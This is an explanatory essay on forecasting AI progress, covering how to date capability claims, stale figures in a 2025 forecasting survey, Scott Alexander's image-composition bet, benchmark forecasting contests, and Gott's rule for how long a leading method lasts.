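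The audit relied on model names in titles and abstracts, so it could calculate a lag for only half the records. It also grouped ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. Some later studies in that group may have used a newer model under the ChatGPT name, which would make the true lag shorter. But Bin Tareaf and colleagues also assumed that each study had used the latest available version of the model family it named, which could understate the lag. When they assumed the earliest version instead, the lag grew about twice as fast.

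Iacono's much smaller audit covers 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. When a study appeared, the newest model in it was a median of 281 days old. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. Thirty-five studies included a model family that already had a successor, and only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model.

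Iacono chose the studies by hand to cover a wide range of subjects, with help from a language model, and coded them alone. All 40 happened to include an OpenAI system. The figures describe only those 40 studies and can't show how common the problem is. But even a recent study can still use old models. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 had used models between 455 and 722 days old.

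More usefully, Iacono distinguishes the age of a model from whether a claim is still current. An old study remains evidence about the system it tested, and some of its conclusions may outlast that system. Students, for example, could come to trust a tutoring program in much the same way with next year's model. Rankings, pass rates and statements about what AI can't do go out of date much faster. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, OpenAI reported 33.2 percent for GPT-4o and 74.9 percent for GPT-5, though the two tests used different set-ups.

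For a forecaster, the delay before publication is only part of the age of a result:

age of the evidence = age of the model at publication + time since publication

By Iacono's figures, a typical journal article from a year ago would describe a model about two years old. This is a rough guess for papers that give no details, and the model's actual release date is always better.

### Outdated figures in a forecasting survey

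The audits show that stale results are common, but they don't show that stale results make forecasts worse. A more direct case is an AI Digest survey that asked people around the start of 2025 to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. The research organisation Epoch AI later analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Two of the questions included starting figures that were out of date by the time at least some of the 421 participants answered.

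One survey question asked for a forecast of the best score on SWE-bench Verified. The form first listed the record as 55 percent, although OpenAI had announced 71.7 percent for its o3 model. The organisers updated the figure several weeks after the survey opened. Some respondents who expected slow progress used 55 percent as the starting point in their reasoning.

The median forecast was 88 percent and the result was 80.9. The old figure was too low a starting point, which should have made forecasts too low, so it can't explain why the median was too high. If anything, the median would have been even higher without it. If the old figure had influenced everyone's estimates as strongly as the wheel of fortune did, the 16.7-point gap between the two starting scores would have lowered the forecasts by about six points. The true effect was probably smaller, because only some people used the old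 figure.

The forecasts were wrong because people expected too much progress. A forecast of 88 percent, from a starting point of 71.7 percent, meant that AI would solve well over half of the remaining problems within the year. It actually solved about a third of them.

The other question was about the combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The starting figure on the form was $4.7 billion, which included a number for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of 2024 the total was around $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, which was $14.4 billion below the result of $30.4 billion.

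Here the old figure did contribute, and there are two reasonable ways to estimate how much:

- Epoch AI read the reasons that participants gave and found that many expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which would have closed about 22 percent of the shortfall.
- The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure on the form. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, which would have closed about 40 percent.

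The second method assumes that people multiplied the figure they had, though some probably just picked a round number. So the outdated figure accounts for between a fifth and two fifths of the error in dollars. Most of the rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year and people had expected it to double or triple.

For a third question, the starting figure was up to date but about five points too high. In OpenAI's own test, o3 had raised the record on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2 percent to about 24 percent. But Epoch AI's tests decided the outcome of the question, and Epoch AI's highest figure for o3 was about 18.7 percent.

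### Bringing image generation up to date

Image generation is a good subject to practise on because people still use its old faults, three in particular, to argue that AI progress is shallow. The dates in the table are approximate because nobody ran the same test on every leading system throughout the period.

| Fault | When it was a fair description | When leading systems had largely fixed it | Where it lasted longer |
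|---|---|---|---|
| Hands with extra or fused fingers | 2022 | During 2023, with Midjourney's fifth version in March as an early sign | Weaker models, crowds, and hands that overlap or grip something |
| Garbled lettering | Early 2022 | Short signs in laboratories by mid-2022 and in public products by late 2023; longer text from 2025 | Small print and long passages |
| Wrong number of objects | 2023 | Around 2024 and 2025, for up to about four objects | Larger numbers |

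The lettering example went out of date fastest. When OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 in April 2022, its researchers listed coherent text among the model's weaknesses and showed failed attempts at a sign reading "deep learning". Within about two months, Google's Imagen and Parti could spell short signs. The public couldn't use them, so for more than a year most people had tools that couldn't spell, even though the best systems could. A forecast about laboratories should start from the best systems, and one about products should start from the tools available to the public.

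Progress on hands and bodies was uneven too. In June 2024, more than a year after Midjourney improved, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which became notorious for mangled pictures of people lying on grass. Someone who tried only that model would have concluded that image generators still couldn't draw people.

Counting is the least settled of the three. In 2023, Stable Diffusion 1.5 got the number right in about a third of GenEval's counting prompts, and in 2026 the small model FLUX.2 [klein] got it right in 79.1 percent. But those prompts ask for at most four objects, so a model can do well on them and still fail to draw eleven candles.

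It is harder to say what the best systems of late 2026 still get wrong. FLUX.2 [klein] has low GenEval scores for positions and paired colours, but the same family includes stronger models, so treating those scores as the state of the art would be the kind of stale comparison that Gringras and Salahshoor describe. GenEval's unreliable detector may also make FLUX.2 [klein] look worse than it is.

The most likely remaining weaknesses are large exact counts, scenes where several objects each have their own properties and position, and long descriptions where one mistake spoils the result. Models were still failing on simpler versions of these tasks in 2026, but those failures don't provide a measured failure rate for the best systems. A forecaster who needs one would do better to try some prompts of their own on the strongest model available, which takes an afternoon. Video calls for the same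 testing, because the faults people remember there can be just as old.

### Detectors that missed diffusion images

Old comparisons can also make technology look better than it is. In 2020, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues trained a network to detect generated images, using fakes from only one GAN, StyleGAN's predecessor ProgressiveGAN. The network also detected images from many other generators, including StyleGAN2. A forecaster at the time could reasonably have assumed that software would keep detecting generated images.

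Then diffusion models took over, and detectors trained on GAN pictures mistook many of the new images for real photographs. Ojha, Li and Lee argued in 2023 that such a detector learns the traces a GAN leaves in a picture rather than what makes a photograph real, and therefore classifies anything without those traces as real. Diffusion models leave different traces, so their pictures passed as real. Ojha and colleagues did much better by comparing images using features from CLIP, which had not been trained to tell real pictures from fakes.

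This is an exception to Bowman's point that old successes are usually safe to rely on. They are safe when the task stays the same and developers keep improving the system. A detector's task changes whenever somebody invents a new kind of generator, and a score from before the change is weak evidence of performance after it. Forecasts about spam filters, plagiarism checkers or content moderation have the same weakness. A forecaster should check which generators the detector was tested on, as well as when.

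### A checklist for dating a comparison

These checks apply to any claim about what AI can or can't do that will be used as the starting point of a forecast. They draw on Bowman's rule for reporting failures and Iacono's proposals for authors, adapted for readers.

1. **Find the original test.** Follow the citation back until it reaches somebody who ran a system and recorded the result. If the trail ends in another summary, treat the claim as undated.
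2. **Write down the exact model and its release date.** "ChatGPT" isn't enough, because the model behind the name has changed many times.
3. **Find the date of the test.** If the paper gives none, use the model's release date as the earliest possibility and the publication date as the latest, and see whether the forecast changes between them.
4. **Check for a stronger model from the same period.** Look at the developer's other models as well as its competitors'. A cheap model is the right choice only if the forecast is about cheap models.
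5. **Check the settings.** Find out whether the system had its reasoning mode, tools, search and worked examples, and how many attempts it got. When the paper is promoting a rival method, look for a better result for the old system elsewhere.
6. **Check how the researchers chose the questions.** If they selected questions that a certain model got wrong, ignore the absolute score.
7. **Decide how quickly the claim goes out of date.** A ranking or a "cannot" needs checking after every major release. A finding about how people behave may last for years, unless it depends on how good the system was.
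8. **Look for the best current result on the same test, from the same evaluator if possible.** If the forecast will resolve on an independent score, a company's own figure may be too high to start from.
9. **If there is no current result, try it.** One clear success disproves "cannot", but it doesn't show that a system is reliable. Twenty successes out of twenty suggest a failure rate below about 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence, on prompts of that kind.
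10. **Redo the forecast from the new figure.** Don't adjust the old answer. If possible, work out the new one before looking at the old one again.
11. **Record the starting point as a dated sentence.** For example: "FLUX.2 [klein], a small model from 2026, drew the right number of objects in 79.1 percent of GenEval's counting prompts, as judged by an object detector." Someone who reads that in 2028 can see what to update, which "AI still can't count" wouldn't tell them.

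## How earlier forecasts turned out

A forecaster with an up-to-date starting point still has to choose a rate of progress. If past forecasts usually underestimated the pace of AI progress, a new one should probably allow for faster progress, and if they usually overestimated it, for slower progress. Several bets, contests and surveys now have results, and their forecasts erred in both directions, depending mostly on the kind of question.

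### Scott Alexander's bet

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complained that DALL-E 2 could draw the things he asked for but confused how they related to each other. He guessed that a few months of research would fix most of this. A reader called Vitor thought fixing it might require general human-level intelligence, and they bet $100 on how well image models would handle such requests three years later.

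Alexander gives the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On June 1, 2025, the best image generator of the day would get ten tries at each of five scenes:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
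- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

Alexander would win if, for at least three scenes, the model got every detail right in at least one of ten pictures. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. The pictures could show robots instead of people, because some models refused to draw people.

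Allowing ten tries per scene makes the test easier than it sounds. If each picture has a probability p of being right, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about half when p is 7 percent. So a model's score depends partly on luck. When Alexander tried Google's Parti in 2022, it got two scenes right within ten pictures and a third on the eleventh.

| Date of test | Best system tested | Score out of 5 | Who judged |
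|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI's raters (Alexander gave it 3) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI's raters |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander (another tester gave it 4) |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT's image generator | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

The result depended heavily on who judged it. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander judged that Imagen had succeeded with the cat, llama and basketball pictures, and said he had won his bet. His readers objected. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI employs people to rate the output of AI models, then showed the pictures to ten of his raters. They clearly accepted only the cat, and split five to five on whether a globe on the llama's rear was a bell. When Chen asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures,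 nobody mentioned the lipstick, farmer or cathedral that the prompts had asked for.

Alexander and the raters scored the same pictures two points apart. The official-looking series in the table did not rise two points from there until December 2024, and even that last score was Alexander's own, because he could no longer reach Chen. The other tester looked at only four pictures per scene and scored Imagen 3 higher because he accepted the fox's lipstick.

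The final result is less doubtful. The generator got all five scenes right on the first try, though Gwern accepted the basketball as red only because the whole picture had a yellow tint. OpenAI had added the generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, over two months before the deadline.

### What the first two scores predicted

The best score rose from 0 to 1 in three months. A straight line through these first two scores would have predicted a score of 3 in March 2023. By Alexander's judging, the best score reached 3 in December 2024, 21 months later.

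The line failed because its first two scores compare two systems from the same spring, not because progress slowed. Google announced Imagen in May 2022, before the bet began, but Alexander needed three months to get someone to run his prompts. The two systems also performed similarly, with Surge AI's raters preferring Imagen's pictures for three of the scenes and DALL-E 2's for the other two.

A line drawn from June 2022 to January 2024 does much better. It rises two points in 19 months and reaches 3 in October 2024, two months too early. Its accuracy may be partly luck, because the scores come from different judges, but a longer period at least covers systems from different years.

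Prediction markets wrongly expected an image model to win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality in 2023. Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, posted the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), which required a win to Chen's satisfaction. Eighty-five people made forecasts, and their pooled probability was 90 percent. On another market, the probability of a win in 2023 was 62 percent.

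The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 90 percent forecast scores 0.81 and the 62 percent forecast 0.38, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Both markets depended on the same event, so they count as one miss. One miss doesn't prove that either crowd was badly calibrated, since one in ten well-calibrated forecasts made at 90 percent should fail.

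Alexander fell one success short of winning in January 2024, when Surge AI had five raters check ten DALL-E 3 pictures of each scene. Nine of the cat pictures and two of the farmer pictures passed. Two astronaut pictures came close, so Chen showed them to people who hadn't seen the prompt. In one, they described the fox as floating in front of the astronaut, not in the astronaut's arms. In the other, they saw a tongue or a cherry where the lipstick should have been. All 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed, so the result depended heavily on using the best system.

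Forecasters on this question had to predict both how far the technology would advance and how a strict judge would rule, and many of them were angry about Chen's verdict. They probably underestimated how often a picture that looks right at a glance has one detail wrong.

Alexander won the bet, but his original guess of "a few months" was much too short. Vitor was wrong about what the task required, though he would have won with a two-year deadline. The case therefore doesn't show that AI always beats expectations or that it always falls short of them. Models took between two and a half and three years to go from getting none of the scenes right to clearly passing, and even then the winning model failed on a longer prompt that combined the fox, the raven, the basketball and a newspaper headline.

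### Irpan's forecast from the change to diffusion

In October 2022 the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan expected at least two more years of obvious improvements in image generation. He placed the field about a third of the way up an S-shaped curve of progress, before its steepest part. Diffusion was a new approach, he wrote, so many people would try it on their own problems and some would make breakthroughs. He also noted that language models were still improving two years after GPT-3.

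The two-year forecast proved accurate. By October 2024, leading generators had mostly stopped drawing extra fingers, could spell short signs and had raised the best score on Alexander's bet. Diffusion also spread well beyond images, as he expected from the early papers on sound, 3D objects and video. A forecast that image generators would stop improving in 2023 would have been much less accurate.

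But Irpan's "at least two years" is a lower bound, so fast progress couldn't have proved it wrong, and it gives little indication of how far the technology would get. Measured by FID, progress was slower after early 2022 than before. The reason he gave also fits only part of what happened. OpenAI describes the system that finally drew all five of Alexander's scenes as autoregressive, so the last step came from a different model family. Irpan may have been right about the direction partly because data, computing power and other methods were improving at the same time.

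Irpan was too cautious about whether models could learn from their own output. The developers of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, had filtered machine-made transcripts out of their training data, and Irpan doubted that models were good enough to learn from such material. He thought that crossing this barrier might require general intelligence. Developers have since found that training on model output often works if something selects the good output, as Feng and colleagues did for their one-step generator. This is probably a narrower kind of self-improvement than Irpan had in mind, but it is one of the methods behind the two years of progress that he forecast correctly in the same post.

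### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

A single bet can't show whether forecasters tend to err in the same direction. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group started a contest with prize money for professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind. The forecasters gave probability distributions for the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

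To compare misses on different scales, divide the progress that happened by the progress that people expected:

pace ratio = (result − starting score) / (forecast − starting score)

A ratio of 1 means the forecast was right. Above 1 it was too slow, and below 1 it was too fast.

The first year's largest error was on MATH, a set of competition problems. The score was forecast to rise from 6.9 percent to 12.7 percent but reached 50.3 percent, a gain 7.5 times as large as forecast. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a starting score of 44 percent, a forecast of 57.1 percent and a result of 67.5 percent, a gain 1.8 times as large as forecast. Models also did somewhat better than expected at recognising actions in short videos.

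The fourth benchmark measured adversarial robustness, which is how well a network classifies pictures altered slightly to fool it. The forecast was 70.4 percent, and the result was somewhat lower. For the same year, the same forecasters greatly underestimated progress on language and mathematics.

The MATH result deserves less weight than people usually give it. Google published the 50.3 percent on the day the question resolved, and the previous record was about 7 percent. If the paper had come out a day later, the same forecast would have been too high. The forecasters' real mistake, whichever day the paper appeared, was giving so little probability to a large jump. Few people had tried anything on MATH yet, which was a good reason to keep the range wide.

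Some of the error may have come from the contest itself. Hypermind limited how wide a distribution people could enter, and one participant thought the limit might explain his miss on MMLU, though probably not on MATH. Hypermind also displayed the current scores, which could have anchored people who knew little about the field. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, also underestimated progress in a separate forecast that Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for and that had no such limits. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

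Some forecasters did better in the second year. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's own forecasts. He had therefore expected slightly more progress on MATH than occurred, though *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts these results as another underestimate. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated progress by the widest margin.

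Steinhardt believed that AI experts did even worse than the forecasters in the first year of this contest, but he had no registered expert predictions to check. He based this on his own expectations and conversations with colleagues.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 covered a wider range of questions. Its 169 participants included experts on threats such as AI and pandemics, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of the AI questions. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

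| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters clearly more so. But all four questions are about one technology, and the forecasts probably erred in the same direction for the same reason. Language models improved quickly, and anyone who didn't expect that was bound to do badly on all four.

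Superforecasters also seem to have underestimated spending on training. *xpt forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives their median forecast for 2024 as $35 million and the experts' as $60 million. Epoch AI estimates that spending had already reached $60 million in 2023, though that estimate is not an official resolution.

These forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they didn't simply expect all technology to progress slowly. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

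Experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Even forecasters with strong general records underestimated AI benchmark results. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the existing trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it showed no advantage over the trend rule.

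The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Their success is therefore weaker support for judging a forecast by past pace than it seems. Scores on MATH changed quickly in 2022, and predicting no change would have been badly wrong.

### Indicators that grew more slowly than expected

The largest set of AI forecasting questions comes from a tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. The tournament had 111 questions, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

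For each question, he found the percentile of the crowd's distribution at which the result fell. If forecasters have no bias, results should be spread evenly across the percentiles. He reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so a high percentile always meant that forecasters had underestimated progress.

He found no evidence of bias across the 69 questions as a whole, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that difference could be due to chance. A forecaster who read only the pooled result would see no need for a correction and would repeat both kinds of error.

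Prieto himself doubts that the other indicators are very informative about AI. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. That may be why this crowd overestimated computing power while the superforecasters of 2022 underestimated spending on AI training. Counts of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in research.

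The crowd was not very accurate in either direction. Its average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, and spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores 0. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was often by a wide margin. Results were more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th percentile and the median.

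Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts made two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. Most of the questions came due before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, so we can learn little from the results about how people forecast after seeing those systems.

### The 2025 survey, question by question

By the start of 2025, people interested in forecasting AI knew that earlier forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. Respondents to AI Digest's survey also expected unusually fast progress, with about half predicting that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. If forecasters overcorrect for past mistakes, this group should have greatly overestimated progress.

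Epoch AI published the median forecasts and the results. The table's starting values date from after OpenAI announced o3, except for revenue, which uses the corrected figure for the end of 2024. The last column shows the percentage of participants whose 80 percent ranges contained the result, which would be around 80 for a well-calibrated group.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Start | Median forecast | Result | Pace ratio | Ranges that held the result |
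|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.5 | 58% |
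| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.2 | 73% |

On benchmarks, this group did well. Two forecasts were nearly exact, two were too slow and one was too fast. If we pool the ranges for the five benchmarks, 81 percent contained the result. (The share for OSWorld may predate a correction, because Epoch AI first recorded its result as 66.3 percent.)

The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck, however. The 40 percent in the table combines forecasts made before people heard about o3's score, which were much too low, with later ones that were somewhat too high. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3's 24 percent, announced in December 2024, had already passed the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures put that median about 30 points below the final result and the median after o3 about 10 points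 above it.

In May 2025, Epoch AI's own analyst expected the score to end the year clearly above 50 percent. He now thinks he read too much into o3's jump. Extrapolating from the jump between DALL-E 2 and Imagen is the same mistake, because one large step between two models is weak evidence of when the next will come.

Some of the results are also less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, so its starting score and its result are not strictly comparable.

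Many participants thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores for fear of alarming regulators or the public. They were predicting what companies would report as well as what models could do, much as Metaculus forecasters had to predict Chen.

The survey also covered the danger levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. Participants gave a 60 percent chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium and a 65 percent chance that the level for acting without supervision would do the same, and both rose. They gave only a 30 percent chance that the level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. Many doubted that a model could give much practical help to someone with only basic training in biology, but that level rose too. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score it. The Brier score over the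 other three is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50 percent each time.

Revenue forecasts were the least accurate in the group, and they were too low. The outdated starting figure on the form explains only part of the error. Only 58 percent of the 80 percent ranges contained the actual result. Public concern about technology barely rose, although some participants had expected job losses and fears about safety to push it above 5 percent.

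People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later, and chance could explain any difference. A forecaster's long-range views are therefore a poor reason to trust or dismiss their forecast for next year. The Forecasting Research Institute found much the same in its tournament, where short-term accuracy barely correlated with views on risks by 2100.

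AI Digest has run the survey again for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes its questions, which cover topics including benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion and won't resolve until the year ends. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, has checked her own 2026 predictions midway through the year. According to *hurtling through 2026* (2026), her prediction that AI systems would not play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old had apparently failed by August.

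### Forecasts that were too fast

The contests leave out people who publish dramatic predictions on their own. The best-known scenario of this kind is AI 2027, which describes very rapid progress from 2025 through 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's own developers at the AI Futures Project, found that measurable progress in the first year had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. That figure combines many measures, but it is comparable to a pace ratio of 0.65, about the same as the survey's miss on SWE-bench Verified.

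*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of published predictions, finds that those made about 2025 in roughly the two preceding years mostly overestimated AI capabilities. Its author adds that people who already expect impressive AI are more likely to make striking near-term predictions. This selection effect probably explains much of the difference between the published predictions and the contests, because people who expect an uneventful year have little reason to write an essay about it, but in a contest they answer the same question as everyone else.

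A forecast's likely error depends on its source. The record suggests that panels of generalists in 2022 underestimated the pace of progress, while people known for predicting an imminent transformation are more likely to overestimate it, even for the same technology.

### What experts expected in 2016

All of these records cover a few years in which language models improved unusually fast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports an earlier survey, from 2016. It is best known for its forecasts of human-level AI, but the researchers surveyed also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks. For each task, they estimated how many years it would take for the chance that AI could do it to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent.

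A researcher who scored these answers in February 2023 judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks. From the experts' median answers he estimated that they had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. He then recalculated it as if they had given different dates:

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every date 1.5 times further away | 0.26 |
| Every date 1.2 times further away | 0.25 |
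| As the experts gave them | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.2 times closer | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |

Shifting the forecasts in either direction would have made them worse, so the experts had no obvious bias. They were still not very accurate. Someone who knew only that 31 percent of the tasks would be done, and gave that figure for every task, would have matched their score of 0.21. The experts got the total about right but were not very good at predicting which tasks would be done first.

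Text and programming advanced faster than the forecasters expected, while games and robots advanced more slowly. They gave a median of ten years for writing good Python code and for turning a photograph into a video, and the scorer counted both as done after six and a half years. They gave four years for beating people at Angry Birds, which no AI system had done, probably because no large laboratory tried very hard.

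Angry Birds also shows a weakness in the scoring. The experts predicted when a task would be *feasible*, meaning that a well-funded laboratory could do it within a year if it wanted to, but the scorer could check only whether somebody had done it in public. Some of his verdicts were debatable, and he put the true number of tasks done at anywhere from 7 to 15. A reader argued that a new chatbot had passed the task of writing a good school essay within weeks of the scoring.

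The same reader found a follow-up survey from the summer of 2022 much less accurate. The experts still placed several milestones about five years away that ChatGPT reached a few months later. At least one milestone had been reached before the survey came out. This suggests that the good total from 2016 was partly luck, or that many experts in 2022 hadn't kept up with the field.

The ten years have now passed. For 28 of the 32 tasks, the experts in 2016 gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do the task by 2026, so scoring the survey again would be a much harder test of whether their forecasts tended to be too early or too late.

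### Errors by kind of question

Forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 and 2022 strongly tended to underestimate progress, but this bias had mostly gone by 2025. A standard upward correction would have improved the earlier forecasts and made the 2025 SWE-bench forecast worse. Forecasters today should probably widen their range to allow for larger jumps before moving their central estimate much. A wider range would have helped with MATH whether or not Google's paper had arrived in time.

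For tasks where every detail has to be right, the evidence is mixed. The markets overestimated the pace of progress on Alexander's five scenes, and benchmark forecasters did the same on adversarial robustness, where an attacker needs only one small weakness. This is possibly because people see an impressive average and assume that reliability will soon follow. But a Mathematical Olympiad proof also has to be right in every step, and AI reached gold-medal level much sooner than the forecasters expected, so a rule that expects slower progress on stricter tasks would have failed there.

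Robustness improved more slowly than generative models did in the one year when both were measured. The evidence comes from a single benchmark, and the shortfall was modest. It is still enough to show that rapid progress in generating text or pictures is a poor reason to expect equally rapid progress in resisting deliberate attacks, so forecasts about robustness should be based on past robustness scores.

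Adoption is harder to judge because none of these contests measured how many people or companies were using AI. The closest questions were about attention, such as the number of research papers and the level of public concern, and forecasters overestimated both. But AI companies' revenue grew much faster in 2025 than even an unusually bullish group expected. Revenue is a sign of use, so it would be wrong to say that adoption in general lags behind benchmarks. AI companies may have gained paying customers faster than expected while most of the public hardly changed its mind about how much technology mattered.

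The revenue result covers only three companies in a single year, and companies can grow quickly from a small base without sustaining that pace, so it does not justify doubling every revenue forecast. Still, the 2025 results were the opposite of what a forecaster would expect after assuming that AI's commercial growth is slow and its benchmark progress is fast.

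## Turning a past pace into a probability

The formula for turning a past pace into a probability depends on whether the forecast is that a leading method will lose its place, that a new one will spread, or that a measured trend will reach some level. The result may then need correcting for earlier mistakes. The arithmetic is easy, but the probability depends heavily on which past cases the forecaster uses.

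### How long a leading method lasts

The simplest estimate uses only how long a method has already led. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the idea in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. If his visit came at a random moment in the Wall's life, there was an even chance that it came in the middle half, leaving the Wall between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The Wall came down 20 years after his visit.

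For a method that has led for A years, Gott's rule gives

probability of replacement within t more years = t / (A + t)

Diffusion models first beat GANs on ImageNet in May 2021, so at the end of 2026 they will have led for about 5.6 years. The chance that they lose the lead by the end of 2028 is then 2 / 7.6, or 26 percent. If the lead wasn't secure until December 2022, when DiT edged past the GAN that had retaken the record, they will have led for only four years, and the chance is 33 percent.

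Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, rejects Gott's argument as a universal rule. Someone who knows when the Wall went up is no longer at a random moment in its life. They should keep their existing beliefs about how long such walls last and discard any duration shorter than the Wall's current age. Gott's numbers follow only if they can't identify any typical time scale. For a woman on her 50th birthday, Gott's rule gives a one in two chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150.

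Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023) gives the rule a better foundation. Suppose a method faces the same risk of replacement every year, but nobody knows how large that risk is, and at first every value from zero to some maximum seems equally likely. Each year the method survives makes the high values less likely. Once it has survived for a while, averaging over the possible values, weighted by how likely each now is, gives very nearly Gott's rule. This doesn't require diffusion to become harder to replace, because only the forecaster's knowledge changes.

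Ord also shows that Gott's rule fails unless the forecaster allows that the yearly risk of replacement could be arbitrarily close to zero. A forecaster who is sure that any AI method has at least a 10 percent chance of being replaced each year should put the chance of replacement within two years at 19 percent or more, but Gott's rule would give 9 percent for a method that had led for twenty years.

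In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott reports several tests of his method. One covered the 313 world leaders in power on the day his first paper came out. By 2003, his 95 percent ranges for their remaining time in office had been right for about 94.5 percent of them. But each range ran from 1/39 of the time the leader had already served to 39 times that, and Caves objects that success is easy with ranges this wide.

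Gott accepts that predictions based on similar cases can be more accurate than his rule. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days on the day of the test. Gott's rule predicted between 3 and 4,953 more days in office, the record of earlier presidents gave a range of 72 to 4,295, and adding the constitutional limits on his term narrowed it to 226 to 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the test.

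Gott's rule most often goes wrong because people use it at the wrong time. Gott wouldn't apply it at a wedding, since the guests are there because the marriage is just starting. Forecasters have a similar problem, because people tend to ask whether a method will be replaced just after it has won or a strong challenger has appeared. The rule would give a method that took the lead a month ago an unreasonable 50 percent chance of losing it within the next month.

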